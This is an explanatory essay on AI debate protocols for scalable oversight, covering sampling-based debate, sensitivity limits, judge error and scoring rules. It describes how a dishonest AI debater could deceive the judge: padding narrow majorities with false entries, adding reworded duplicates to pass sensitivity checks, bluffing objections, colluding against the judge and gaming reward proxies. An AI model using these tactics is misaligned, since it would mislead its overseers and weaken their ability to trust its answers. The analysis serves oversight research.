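In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to give every sub-claim a probability that the prover can't exploit. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed rules that require less of the second debater. The first debater, Alice, divides the claim and commits to an answer for every sub-claim. The second, Bob, either shows that a few mistakes could reverse her conclusion or picks one of her sub-claims at random for a closer look, so he never has to say which of her answers is wrong.

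### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, a number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She divides it into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if the rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she has just given.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-claims. She loses if the result is above ρ.
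4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with better odds for the ones that matter more. Alice has to defend her answer to it, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
5. After d divisions, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

In the earlier example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers qualify. Bob picks one of the 66. Alice then has to divide her claim about that paper into smaller claims about its data and methods, until they reach a claim a person can check.

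As in prover-estimator debate, only Alice divides the claim, so the debaters can't build parallel cases. Unlike the estimator, Bob doesn't commit to any answers, so the transcript never shows which premises he accepts. In effect, he takes the opposite side on whichever sub-claim he draws. Sampling determines where the debaters diverge, and Bob may have no particular reason to think Alice is wrong there.

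### Measuring sensitivity

Let z be Alice's list of answers and f the rule that aggregates them into a conclusion, f(z). A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing all the answers in B would change f(z). For example, if f is majority vote and 66 of 99 answers are yes, any 17 sub-claims answered yes form a sensitive block, since changing those answers leaves 49 yes answers and a majority needs 50.

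Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, which comes from research on how much of an input a program must read to determine the output. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) explain in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it equals, up to a constant factor, randomized certificate complexity, an older measure of how many random checks it takes to verify a result.

There are two ways to calculate it. One is to give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. The weights of all the blocks that contain a given sub-claim may add up to at most 1, and the aim is to make the total as large as possible:

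maximize Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1, for every sub-claim i

The other is to give each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the aim is to make the total as small as possible:

minimize Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the sub-claims in B is at least 1, for every sensitive block B

These are dual linear programs, so their best totals are equal. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as a packing problem and the second as a hitting problem. The packing problem measures how easily a liar can hide a decisive set of errors. The solution to the hitting problem gives Bob a way to spread his checks so that he can catch any such set. He picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of the weights.

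Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignore the other 33, because finding more support wouldn't weaken Alice's conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 have a total weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use rounder fractions. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers qualify but fewer than half do, at least a sixth of all the papers must be false entries among her two thirds, which gives a sensitivity of 2/3 divided by 1/6, or 4.

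The word "fractional" matters here. Only three separate groups of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 papers left over, and the fractional version raises this 3 to 3.9 by letting groups overlap. Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, place it in a series of measures that never decrease:

| Measure | Value for 66 of 99 papers |
|---|---|
| Single answers that would reverse the conclusion | 0 |
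| Separate blocks that would each reverse it | 3 |
| Fractional block sensitivity | 3.9 |
| Fewest answers that settle the conclusion | 50 |

A reader would have to confirm 50 papers for proof, but could check just a handful and still have a good chance of exposing a lie.

### Comparing arguments

| Alice's answers | Rule | Fewest changes that reverse the conclusion | Sensitivity | Chance that Bob picks a false answer if the conclusion is false |
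|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true | majority | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 are true | majority | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| all n are true | all must be true | 1 | n | at least 1/n |
| 3 of 3 are true | two are enough | 2 | 1.5 | at least 67% |

When the majority is 50 papers out of 99, any one of the 50 could overturn it, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. When all n sub-claims must be true, each also needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is n. The last row is the earlier three-document example, and its value of 1.5 matches the one given by the stability measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

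Bob can give the sub-claims different weights. Suppose the contract belongs to this year only if the firm delivered the work and at least two of the three documents say December. Alice says yes to all four sub-claims. The delivery claim gets a weight of 1, because an error there is enough to defeat her, and each document claim gets 1/2, because it takes two errors there. The total is 2.5, so Bob picks the delivery claim 40% of the time and each document claim 20% of the time. If the delivery claim is false, or two of the document claims are, he has a 40% chance of picking a false answer. If he picked all four with equal odds, he would find a false delivery claim only 25% of the time.

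This calculation is easy when a rule treats all the sub-claims alike. An irregular rule could make it hard, because the program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and 99 sub-claims can form about 6 × 10²⁹ different sets. To keep the calculation manageable, Alice would have to use simple rules or short lists.

The limit on sensitivity also restricts the number of cruxes, the sub-claims that could each reverse the conclusion alone. Each crux adds at least 1 to the total, so a limit of 4 allows at most four per division. The argument about the firm's profit would pass, since its only cruxes are the firm's revenue, its costs and the year of its contract. But these rules most favor an argument with no crux, which is surprising given the hope that debaters would isolate one.

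### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is false and her argument passes Bob's sensitivity check.

1. The rule turns Alice's answers into her false conclusion. It would turn the correct answers into the opposite conclusion, so she must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly.
2. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block.
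3. The weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her wrong answers with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies.
5. After d levels, the chance that she is defending a false answer in front of the judge is at least 1/ρ multiplied by itself d times, or ρ^(−d).

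The first step repeats the divergence argument, with the truth in place of the opponent's answers. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but the proof doesn't require him to know any more than the judge about whether its parts are true. In the 2018 game, by contrast, Bob had to work out which half of Alice's prime count was wrong.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so a single run is weak evidence. The chance that n independent runs all miss the false claim is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 191 runs. Each run ends with one question for the judge. If Alice divides every claim into 99 parts, the judge has to answer 191 of the 970,299 (99³) questions at the bottom of the tree.

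Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the 191 questions to one, as Li and colleagues point out, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree. Here, Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 per run.

Sampling is inefficient for sensitive arguments. At a sensitivity of 50, sampling through three levels would take about 374,000 runs. If all 99 sub-claims had to be true at every level, it would take about 2.9 million runs, which is more work than checking the whole tree once.

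Sampling doesn't help the judge with the obfuscated argument in formal logic either. The argument's sensitivity is only 2 at each division, which is within a limit of 4, but after ten divisions Bob would need about 3,070 runs to be 95% sure of finding the one false claim among 1,024. The limit on sensitivity is therefore useful only together with a limit on depth.

### When honesty is the best strategy

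An honest Alice wins every run if she can divide each claim, answer the sub-claims correctly, and keep the sensitivity of every division at or below ρ. Bob can't prevent this, because every sub-claim he could pick has a correct answer that she can defend.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This improves on prover-estimator debate, where Bob's right strategy depends on Alice's and he may have to keep relearning it. The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, not only on average. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable as a result, but they report no experiments.

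This could fail in training, partly because honesty is rewarded only slightly more than lying if each run counts separately. In the three-level example, a liar could win about 98% of runs, compared with 100% for an honest debater. Training would have to detect that difference despite other noise.

The other arises when the true majority is narrow. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers really do support the assumption. Alice would be right to call it justified, but her honest count has a sensitivity of 60/11, or about 5.5, so she loses at once under a limit of 4. The smallest count that passes is 66. If she adds six false entries to reach it, Bob has only a 9% chance of picking one of them, so she would survive more than nine runs in ten. This is consistent with the theorem, which promises an honest Alice a win only when a sufficiently stable argument exists. But a developer who rewarded her for each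 run she survived would teach her to exaggerate narrow majorities. Requiring her to survive all 191 runs would remove most of that incentive, although the honest answer would still lose.

### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on such arguments. Their bound holds even if Bob is honest and helpful, and he and the judge can see the whole tree before deciding what to ask. If the tree has d levels and every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge still need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the human to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε. At a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, 95% accuracy takes at least 58 answers. The protocol uses 191, about 3.3 times as many.

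The packing problem explains why. However Bob and the judge spread their checks over the 66 papers, some group of 17 receives no more than 17/66 of the checks, because that is the average for such groups. They can't tell whether those 17 papers are false or sound until they check one. The same is true at the next level down, so the chances of checking a false item at each level multiply.

This proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. It also assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the debaters and the judge can put questions to it but can't see how it produces answers.

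*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a box with a known structure, whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k points, so if an AI commits in advance to a false set of answers, they will differ from the true ones almost everywhere, and one question at a random point is nearly certain to expose it. The method suits a database, which a standard technique can extend to a polynomial. It's hard to see how it could suit a person, who would have to answer at points that don't correspond to any real question. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could, in effect, read the code of human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

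### Does this need two debaters?

Bob calculates weights and draws lots, which an ordinary program could do. Chen and Kalai, working with Xi, remove the second debater. They assume that a result is robust, meaning that it stays the same if no more than a share ε of the human answers behind it are wrong. If the result is false, more than that share of the answers must be wrong, and 2/ε random checks will miss all the wrong ones at most 14% of the time. The conclusion about the 66 papers would stay the same with up to 16 wrong answers out of 99, so about 13 checks would be enough.

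Li and colleagues treat this robustness as a special case of low sensitivity in which every sub-claim gets the same weight. The two methods suit different tasks, however, because Chen and colleagues need a full description of the computation at the start, while Alice can divide her claims as the debate proceeds. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave it to future experiments to determine which realistic tasks are robust enough.

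If a program can sample the sub-claims, a second debater is justified only by the parts of the argument that sampling can't test, such as whether the aggregation rule is right. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check this, and that Alice loses if she proposes a division that fails the check.

### If the judge makes mistakes

The proofs also treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Since an honest Alice never loses a run, the judge can reject her answer after a single loss. But if the judge gets 1% of questions wrong at random, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs.

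Counting Alice's losses would deal with random mistakes. Over 900 runs, an honest Alice would lose about 9 and a dishonest one at least 23 on average, and this difference is usually enough to tell them apart. This method needs nearly five times as many human answers as before.

Repeating the checks doesn't help with questions that people consistently get wrong, since Alice could build her false argument on them and pass every check. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* calls such errors a weak point for debate and discusses ways to strengthen a protocol against them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person checking a single AI's claims, includes human error in its guarantees. Anyone applying the method must supply two rates for each round, neither of which appears in Li and colleagues' bounds: how often a check passes a false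 claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

A judge's mistakes can also have a larger effect when debaters are learning from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts. The paper constructs problems that a learner could master after d mistakes if every verdict were correct. With k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k for every learner. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

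### Ninety-nine papers and one dataset

The sensitivity formula counts sub-claims regardless of where they came from, so it can count copies as independent support. Low sensitivity therefore may not mean, as intended, that an argument can survive a few errors.

Suppose all 99 papers analyze the same dataset. The effect depends on whether the judge can see a flaw in the dataset by reading one paper. If the dataset contains an obvious error that makes every paper unsound, all 66 of Alice's yes answers are false, and Bob is certain to pick a false one on his first try. The guarantee of a 26% chance still holds, and duplication makes the real chance higher. However, the lower bound no longer applies, because the 99 questions are really one question about the dataset, which the judge needs to ask only once.

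The more worrying case is when each paper reports the data accurately, but the data are misleading because they come from an unusual group of people. Alice's 66 answers are then true, but applying the majority rule leads to the wrong conclusion that the assumption is justified. Bob won't find a false sub-claim however many he samples. This is consistent with the proof, which requires a rule that gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims are answered correctly, and counting papers no longer meets that requirement.

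A similar problem arises with juries. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each of 99 papers had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the papers were all right or all wrong together, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, the same as one paper. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a courtroom, and often experts on a panel, are closer to the second case because their votes all depend on the same evidence, even if they don't influence each other.

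In medical research, for example, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for papers that used a large American health survey to study the same cause and outcome in the same population as another paper. They found 411, covering 156 pairs of causes and outcomes. Twelve of the papers were from 2022 and 198 were from 2024.

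Three of these papers reported that vitamin D levels are associated with depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. A majority vote would favor the three papers, which Maupin and colleagues consider unsound. If the sub-claim is that a paper's analysis is adequate, a judge who knows about diet will reject whichever of the three Bob picks. If the sub-claim is only that the paper correctly reports an association in the survey, the judge may have to accept it.

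Alice could also use copies to get past the sensitivity check. With three papers in favor and one against, changing any one of the three breaks the majority, so the sensitivity is 3. If she adds six reworded versions of the same analysis, nine out of ten are in favor. Breaking the majority then takes four changes, and the sensitivity falls to 2.25. The argument looks more robust, although the copies add no new evidence about vitamin D.

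The remedy is to make the dataset a separate sub-claim. The rule would then require the dataset to be representative and most of the papers to support the assumption. The dataset gets a weight of 1 because everything depends on it, which raises the sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob would now check the dataset about 20% of the time and any particular paper about 1% of the time. Under a limit of 4, Alice would lose with 66 supporting papers and would need at least 74.

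But somebody has to notice that the papers share a dataset, and the rules give Bob no turn to point it out. He can only calculate, sample and wait for the judge. A judge who reads one paper per run has no reason to compare it with the others, and automatic checks may not help. Maupin and colleagues used language models to produce reworded versions of published papers, with altered figures, spending about two hours on each. They ran three of these versions through a leading plagiarism detector, and none exceeded the usual 5% warning threshold for similarity to any single source.

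## Scoring debaters so that conceding a true point pays

Under the sampling rules, Bob never says which of Alice's sub-claims he accepts. When both sides argue freely, shared premises exist only if debaters concede some of their opponents' points. A reward for winning gives them little reason to do so.

In the profit debate, the debater arguing for a loss knows that the costs were 97 million but could claim that they were 101 million. If the judge believes this, that debater wins whichever year the contract belongs to. If the judge doesn't, the debater can still win on the contract. As long as the judge picks a winner and ignores failed claims, disputing the costs adds a second chance to win without risk, and so does disputing anything else that might help.

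Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to decide the whole debate on one refuted point, so that a single false claim could lose it. This helps only if the judge follows the rule. They also let both debaters defend the same answer, so that neither has to argue for something false, but that isn't possible when the experimenter assigns opposite answers.

Asking debaters to concede true points doesn't mean they are rewarded for it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training with an AI judge, a model called Alice writes a solution and one called Bob comments on it. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's votes that go to her solution, and Bob's is 1 minus that share. One of Bob's prompts instructs him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws. If he confirms a correct solution and every vote goes to Alice, his reward is zero.

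Abandoning a whole position hurts a debater's chances even more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people. On trials where the two disagreed, the models succeeded 71% of the time if they held their position and 8% if they abandoned it. This gap is unsurprising, and it doesn't show what happens when a debater accepts one premise but keeps its conclusion. But a model trained on wins and losses could learn from such cases to avoid agreeing with anyone.

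Experimenters have sometimes wanted to prevent concessions too. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lists them as a frequent failure because models gave up their assigned answers even when prompted not to. But debaters assigned the wrong answer conceded much more often, which helped the judge choose correctly.

### The price of a failed objection

Here is a simple illustration with made-up payoffs. A debater who contests a point gains g if the judge upholds the objection and loses c if the judge rejects it. Conceding scores zero. If the debater has a chance p of winning the point, contesting it is worth, on average,

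p × g − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if

p > c / (g + c)

With g = 1 and c = 2, the threshold is two thirds. With c = 0, it is zero, and a debater should contest everything. Suppose the loss side is considering three objections:

| The loss side's objection | Chance of winning it | Average payoff if c = 0 | Average payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The costs were 101 million | 10% | +0.1 | −1.7 |
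| The customer hadn't signed off the work by December | 80% | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| The contract was worth less than 5 million | 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The penalty makes the loss side drop the lie about the costs and keep its objection about the sign-off. But the penalty also makes that side drop an objection that has an even chance of succeeding, so a concession may be only tactical, as in the OpenAI debates.

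A bigger problem arises when both sides agree on the odds. If the loss side has a chance p of winning a point, the profit side has a chance 1 − p. With a threshold of two thirds, neither side wants to argue about any point where p is between one third and two thirds. The debaters are least certain about those points, and everyone would learn the most from having a judge check them.

Keeping a prize for the whole debate helps with this. Suppose the year of the contract decides the debate, and winning earns another 10 points. The loss side should then contest the year if its chance of winning that point is better than 2/13, or about 15%, while the threshold for harmless points stays at two thirds. But a lie that would decide the debate also becomes worth telling if it has more than about a 15% chance of fooling the judge. A larger prize makes debaters more willing both to contest the crux and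 to invent one.

A proposal for scoring people who assess scientific papers, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), also makes failed criticism cost more than successful criticism earns. It warns that people who dislike risk will criticize even less than the average payoffs suggest, and it recommends a smaller penalty or a cap on stakes if criticism becomes too rare. (Prover-estimator debate has its own version of the zero option, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the prover say that an estimate is about right.)

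### Scoring every turn

Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring each statement separately. One side makes a proposal, then the two sides take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would decisively defeat the previous one if left unanswered. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. Scores add up over the debate, which may stop after any turn.

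In the essay's example, somebody asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes.

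Both AIs finish on −1. The second would have scored 0 by conceding at the start, which the rule is meant to encourage. But the first gets the same score even though its proposal survived, so a convincing bad objection can hurt a debater who was right all along.

Demski assumes that every bad argument, including every bad objection, has a flaw that someone can explain to the judge. If both debaters are otherwise honest, a false objection gains 1 point and then loses 2 when the opponent exposes it, so conceding is better. The penalty has to be larger than the gain because if both were 1 point, a debater would lose nothing overall by bluffing, and could keep doing it in the hope that the debate stopped before the opponent replied. With the larger penalty, and an opponent who always exposes the bluff when given a turn, bluffing gains points on average only if the debate has more than an even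 chance of stopping before the opponent's reply.

Adding up the scores also means that a debater who has told one lie has no special reason to tell another. If a single verdict decides the whole debate instead, a losing debater's best strategy is to attack every remaining argument, however small the chance of success.

In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that the first debater can lie and the second can concede. If the second debater expects the liar to find a convincing reply, an honest objection would gain 1 point and then lose 2, so conceding is better. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, and that the rule works only if the chance of such a reply is always below 50%. The problem is worse because honest debates under this rule are also very short. A second debater with no honest objection concedes immediately, so a transcript with one proposal and one concession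 could come from two honest debaters or from a liar and an opponent who gave up.

Shah's other objection applies to any scoring rule that relies on the judge's reactions. If every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, so no way of awarding points can make honesty the only stable strategy.

Rewards that don't add up to zero may also let debaters cooperate against the judge. Demski quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik, in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but stay quiet if it makes both sides lose. Demski replies that the worry about collusion treats training too much like a negotiation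 between people. If training rewards each move for its immediate results, debaters should learn to attack even when both would do better by holding back. He accepts that a model might still learn to collude for other reasons.

He later added a note to the essay admitting that it gives little reason to prefer his scoring to the zero-sum kind. He had wanted to stop dishonest debaters from arguing forever. But if they can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't identify the honest side under either rule. If such replies are hard to find, a dishonest debater will probably run out of them anyway. The penalty is still useful for discouraging weak objections, but it can't make up for a judge who often upholds them.

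### Four other things to reward

A designer could instead reward the features of a structured disagreement directly. Each of these rewards has an obvious exploit.

| What earns the reward | Behavior the designer wants | Cheapest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted premises | accepting an opponent's true sub-claims | agreeing on trivia |
| New arguments | adding support instead of repeating a point | adding irrelevant points |
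| Naming the crux | identifying the disagreement that decides the question | naming a point that is easy to win |
| Calibrated confidence | giving weak claims low probabilities | making only safe claims |

No published experiment appears to have rewarded debaters directly for sharing premises. The closest is a cooperative task in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025). Language models worked out the weights of colored blocks together, while another model made suggestions that could help or mislead them. In preliminary tests, rewarding the models for reaching consensus often made their claims less accurate.

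The researchers therefore left agreement out of the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do the task well, and added a penalty if its response changed too much when the prompt said the suggestion definitely wouldn't help. The aim was to teach the model to accept a suggestion for its content and not just because somebody had made it. They then scored each group by multiplying the share of its agreed propositions that were correct by the number agreed, so a group couldn't do well by agreeing on one or two easy facts. The models trained this way scored 14.06 out of a possible 37, and the next best method scored 9.56.

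This suggests that agreement may be safer to measure than to reward. However, the models had no opponent to beat, and the researchers knew the blocks' real weights, whereas a judge in AI debate usually can't check whether the agreed premises are correct. The block task also has a fixed list of propositions, but debaters can invent as many as they like and agree on trivial ones, such as that the firm has a name, an address and a bank account.

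The proposal for scientific publishing partly solves the problem of trivial concessions. It scores each assessment against a reference forecast, which removes the gain from endorsing what everyone already knows. In the profit debate, accepting that the firm has an address would earn nothing, but accepting a surprising delivery date might earn a lot if the judge later confirmed it. The proof covers only a single assessor whose choices don't affect the outcome, and the proposal leaves open whether a group could coordinate on uninformative answers.

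*ToMAP* (2025) trained a model to persuade others and found that the model tended to repeat earlier turns. To encourage new arguments, the paper added a penalty for repetition to the main reward for persuasion. A debater could avoid such a penalty by raising one irrelevant point after another, as both sides do in the novelty debate.

Rewarding debaters for naming the crux gives each one a reason to pick the point of dispute that suits it best. The comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* include an example of how this could happen. One debater shows that 2 + 2 = 4 by dividing the sum into three smaller ones. The other says that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5. When asked which step of the first argument is wrong, the second debater says it doesn't know and demands to be told which of its own steps is wrong. A judge who accepts this request spends the debate examining the false argument,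 which the dishonest debater can keep extending. Here somebody only has to check 2 + 3, but in a longer argument the judge might not be able to find the mistake. The designer could reward only points that would change the main answer under the agreed aggregation rule. That would exclude the bank's credit limit, but a debater could still choose the easiest of several cruxes.

Calibrated confidence is the only one of the four with a standard scoring method. Under the Brier score, a debater who thinks an objection has a 70% chance of succeeding should say 70%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming to be certain. The score penalizes bluffing while letting the debater take a position between full acceptance and full denial. A debater can still lower its average penalty by adding claims that are bound to succeed, such as that the firm had some revenue. And if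 the judge's verdict counts as the truth, the debater learns to predict the judge, including the judge's mistakes.

### Debaters who expect to win

A threshold of two thirds discourages weak objections only if debaters have a reasonable idea of their chances. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, by Prasad and Nguyen, tested whether language models do, using ten models in 60 policy debates. Each debate had three rounds, and after each round both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side could win, so the two ratings should have added to 100.

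The models' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. The researchers also had models debate identical copies of themselves, and in one version told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Opponent | Average confidence at the start | Average confidence at the end | Above the two-thirds threshold? |
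|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83% | throughout |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | only by the end |
| An identical copy, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | no |

The last column is a rough comparison, because the models rated their chances of winning the whole debate, not a single point. A debater that is sure of winning might accept a minor premise more readily, since it expects to win anyway. But if models are equally overconfident about individual points, they will contest many that they should concede. A model that believes it has an 83% chance expects to gain about 0.5 points by contesting. If its real chance is 50%, it loses 0.5 points on average.

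The designer could raise the penalty. To make a debater with 83% confidence concede, a failed objection would have to lose about five times as many points as a successful one gains. A well-calibrated debater would then withhold an objection with an 80% chance of succeeding.

Prasad and Nguyen used a panel of language models to choose the winners, and the panel's verdicts are weak evidence about who deserved to win. But the main finding doesn't depend on the panel, since two opponents can't both have a 75% chance of winning.

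Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with newer models. Later studies have measured confidence in debates where models share answers and try to agree, and they give little reason to think that the problem has gone away:

- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested Ministral, Qwen and Llama models. Depending on the model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1% and was right 14.4% of the time.
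- In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), average confidence before discussion was 99.5% for correct answers to a difficult multiple-choice test and 97.2% for wrong ones.
- *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in the first round, but only 0.10 with being correct. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right about 58% of the time.

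That 58% is below the two-thirds threshold. If the same figure held for individual objections, a debater who contested only when at least 90% confident would still lose about a quarter of a point per objection on average. No threshold works well when nearly every score is close to 100, because the scores hardly distinguish strong objections from weak ones.

A model that states high confidence may still change its answer after an objection, so researchers should measure concessions directly. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers against criticism didn't become less confident. But in 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence, and the discussion corrected it.

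Telling models about the payoff may not help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a cooperative debate in which the prompt promised a fixed payoff for each correct answer. With this prompt, models were not significantly less likely to abandon correct answers after reading other models' answers, and in many cases they did so more often. Conceding true points means giving way more often rather than less, but it also requires debaters to act on a stated reward, which these models didn't do reliably.

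Training could work better than instructions, because it reinforces whatever scores higher on average, even if the model can't state its chances. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward models for giving correct answers high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, and for using each other's confidence scores in discussion. This requires questions with known answers. A designer could train debaters on such questions, but would then have to test whether they stay calibrated and keep conceding true points when nobody can check the answer.

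## Letting debaters name the crux and change sides

Designers use scoring rules to get concessions from debaters who must still defend an assigned answer. They can instead drop the assignment and let the debaters change their minds. This idea comes from a technique people use with each other.

### Double crux

Double crux comes from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose you believe A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and your partner doesn't. Together you look for another statement, B, that meets three conditions:

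- You believe B and your partner doesn't.
- If you learned that B was false, you would give up A.
- If your partner learned that B was true, your partner would accept A.

B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, you can look for a crux of B, and so on until you reach something you could research.

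CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone checks whether B is true, because you and your partner now agree that whether A is true depends on whether B is. You have found a point of divergence and agreed on an aggregation rule, as both sides do in the profit dispute.

Some disagreements have no single statement like this. Each person might have eight reasons for their view, any five of which would be enough to support it. Similarly, no single paper decides whether most of 99 papers support an assumption. CFAR also admits that its advice on finding cruxes is the weakest part of the method.

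The technique requires good faith and a willingness to be wrong. In most arguments, people hide how their beliefs fit together so that opponents can't attack those beliefs, and each side wastes time guessing what would change the other's mind. Candid partners can tell each other, because each knows best how their own beliefs fit together. But a zero-sum debate gives debaters little reason to be candid, and a language model may be unable to identify which of its own beliefs matter most.

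### Disagreement Resolution turn by turn

Jiang and colleagues adapted double crux for AI oversight in a protocol called Disagreement Resolution, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They call the two models consultants. It works like this:

1. Each consultant answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. The discussion goes ahead only if the answers differ.
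2. Each consultant reads the other's latest answer and reasoning and identifies the crux of the disagreement.
3. Each one updates its confidence in the two answers.
4. Each one keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
5. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise, the consultants repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to five turns.
6. The judge learns whether the consultants agree, reads their final positions, and gives an answer. The judge may overrule a consensus.

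The prompt given to the models is looser than this description. It requires each consultant to list every concrete conflict and mark whose argument is stronger on each, but it doesn't require them to identify which conflict would settle the question. The crux may therefore not stand out in the list.

In one example from the experiment, the puzzle was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The consultants had to choose the right intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is correct because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. After reading each other's reasoning, both switched, so they still disagreed. On the next turn, both switched back. On the third turn, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 and Claude kept it, pointing out that GPT-4o's solution, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the 7s.

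That was the crux, and the rules of the puzzle settle it. But GPT-4o changed its answer in the same turn that Claude raised the objection, before it could have read it. Its stated reason was that Claude's solution reached 24 and its own earlier one didn't. When the two models debated the same puzzle with fixed answers, Claude made the same objection in the fourth round, and the judge also chose 3/7.

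### Results against debate and double consultancy

Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from three hard tests: GPQA, SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). They kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were the judges.

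In the debates, each model spent five rounds defending the answer it had originally given. In double consultancy, each model wrote five turns of argument. The table gives the judges' average accuracy, and the last row shows how often the better model in each pair was right by itself.

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
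| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

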